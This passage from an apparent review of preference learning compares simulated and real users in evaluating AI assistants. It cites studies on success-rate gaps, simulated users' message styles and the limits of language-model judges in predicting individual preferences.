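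Asking a single user to repeat her original choices after a few days gives a baseline for how often she reverses them. If she reverses three in ten after three days and three in ten after six months, there is no sign that her preferences have changed. If she reverses six in ten after six months, the assistant should give her recent choices more weight and ask whether her needs have changed.

### Simulated users and real ones

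Most results on preference learning depend on simulated users, so it matters how closely these resemble people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same customer-service assistant on 165 tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

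Simulated users can understate or overstate how well an assistant does with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks where an assistant never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. The differences between simulated and real success rates were larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Changing only the model that played the user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

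Both studies gave users a fixed goal, but preference learning also depends on a user's taste. Gröner and Chiou compared simulated and real users on a simplified version of the editing task that Gao and colleagues used for CIPHER. Two methods of learning from edits helped after a single example in simulation, but only the one that kept a written list of preferences improved significantly with people. The researchers hesitated to call that method better because the eight people in its group seemed mostly to have deleted sentences. When adapting summaries for children, GPT-4o wrote an average of 157 tokens and people wrote 88, so a simulated user could easily give the wrong answer to a question about preferred length.

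Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulation ranked the four models in broadly the same order as people did. But it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and it was more influenced than people were by where a response appeared on the screen.

Studies of other steps in personalisation found similar problems. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people checked the facts and preferences that models had extracted from conversations. They judged an additional 22% of them problematic when the conversations came from real users rather than synthetic ones. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language-model judges predicted whether people would like parts of a personalised research report no better than if they had always given the most common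 answer.

Simulated users are therefore reasonably good for comparing methods but poor for deciding whether an assistant has understood a particular person. AssistanceZero trained an assistant with simulated users and then tested it with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many assistants in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Only a user's own choices can show whether she prefers short summaries or bullet points.
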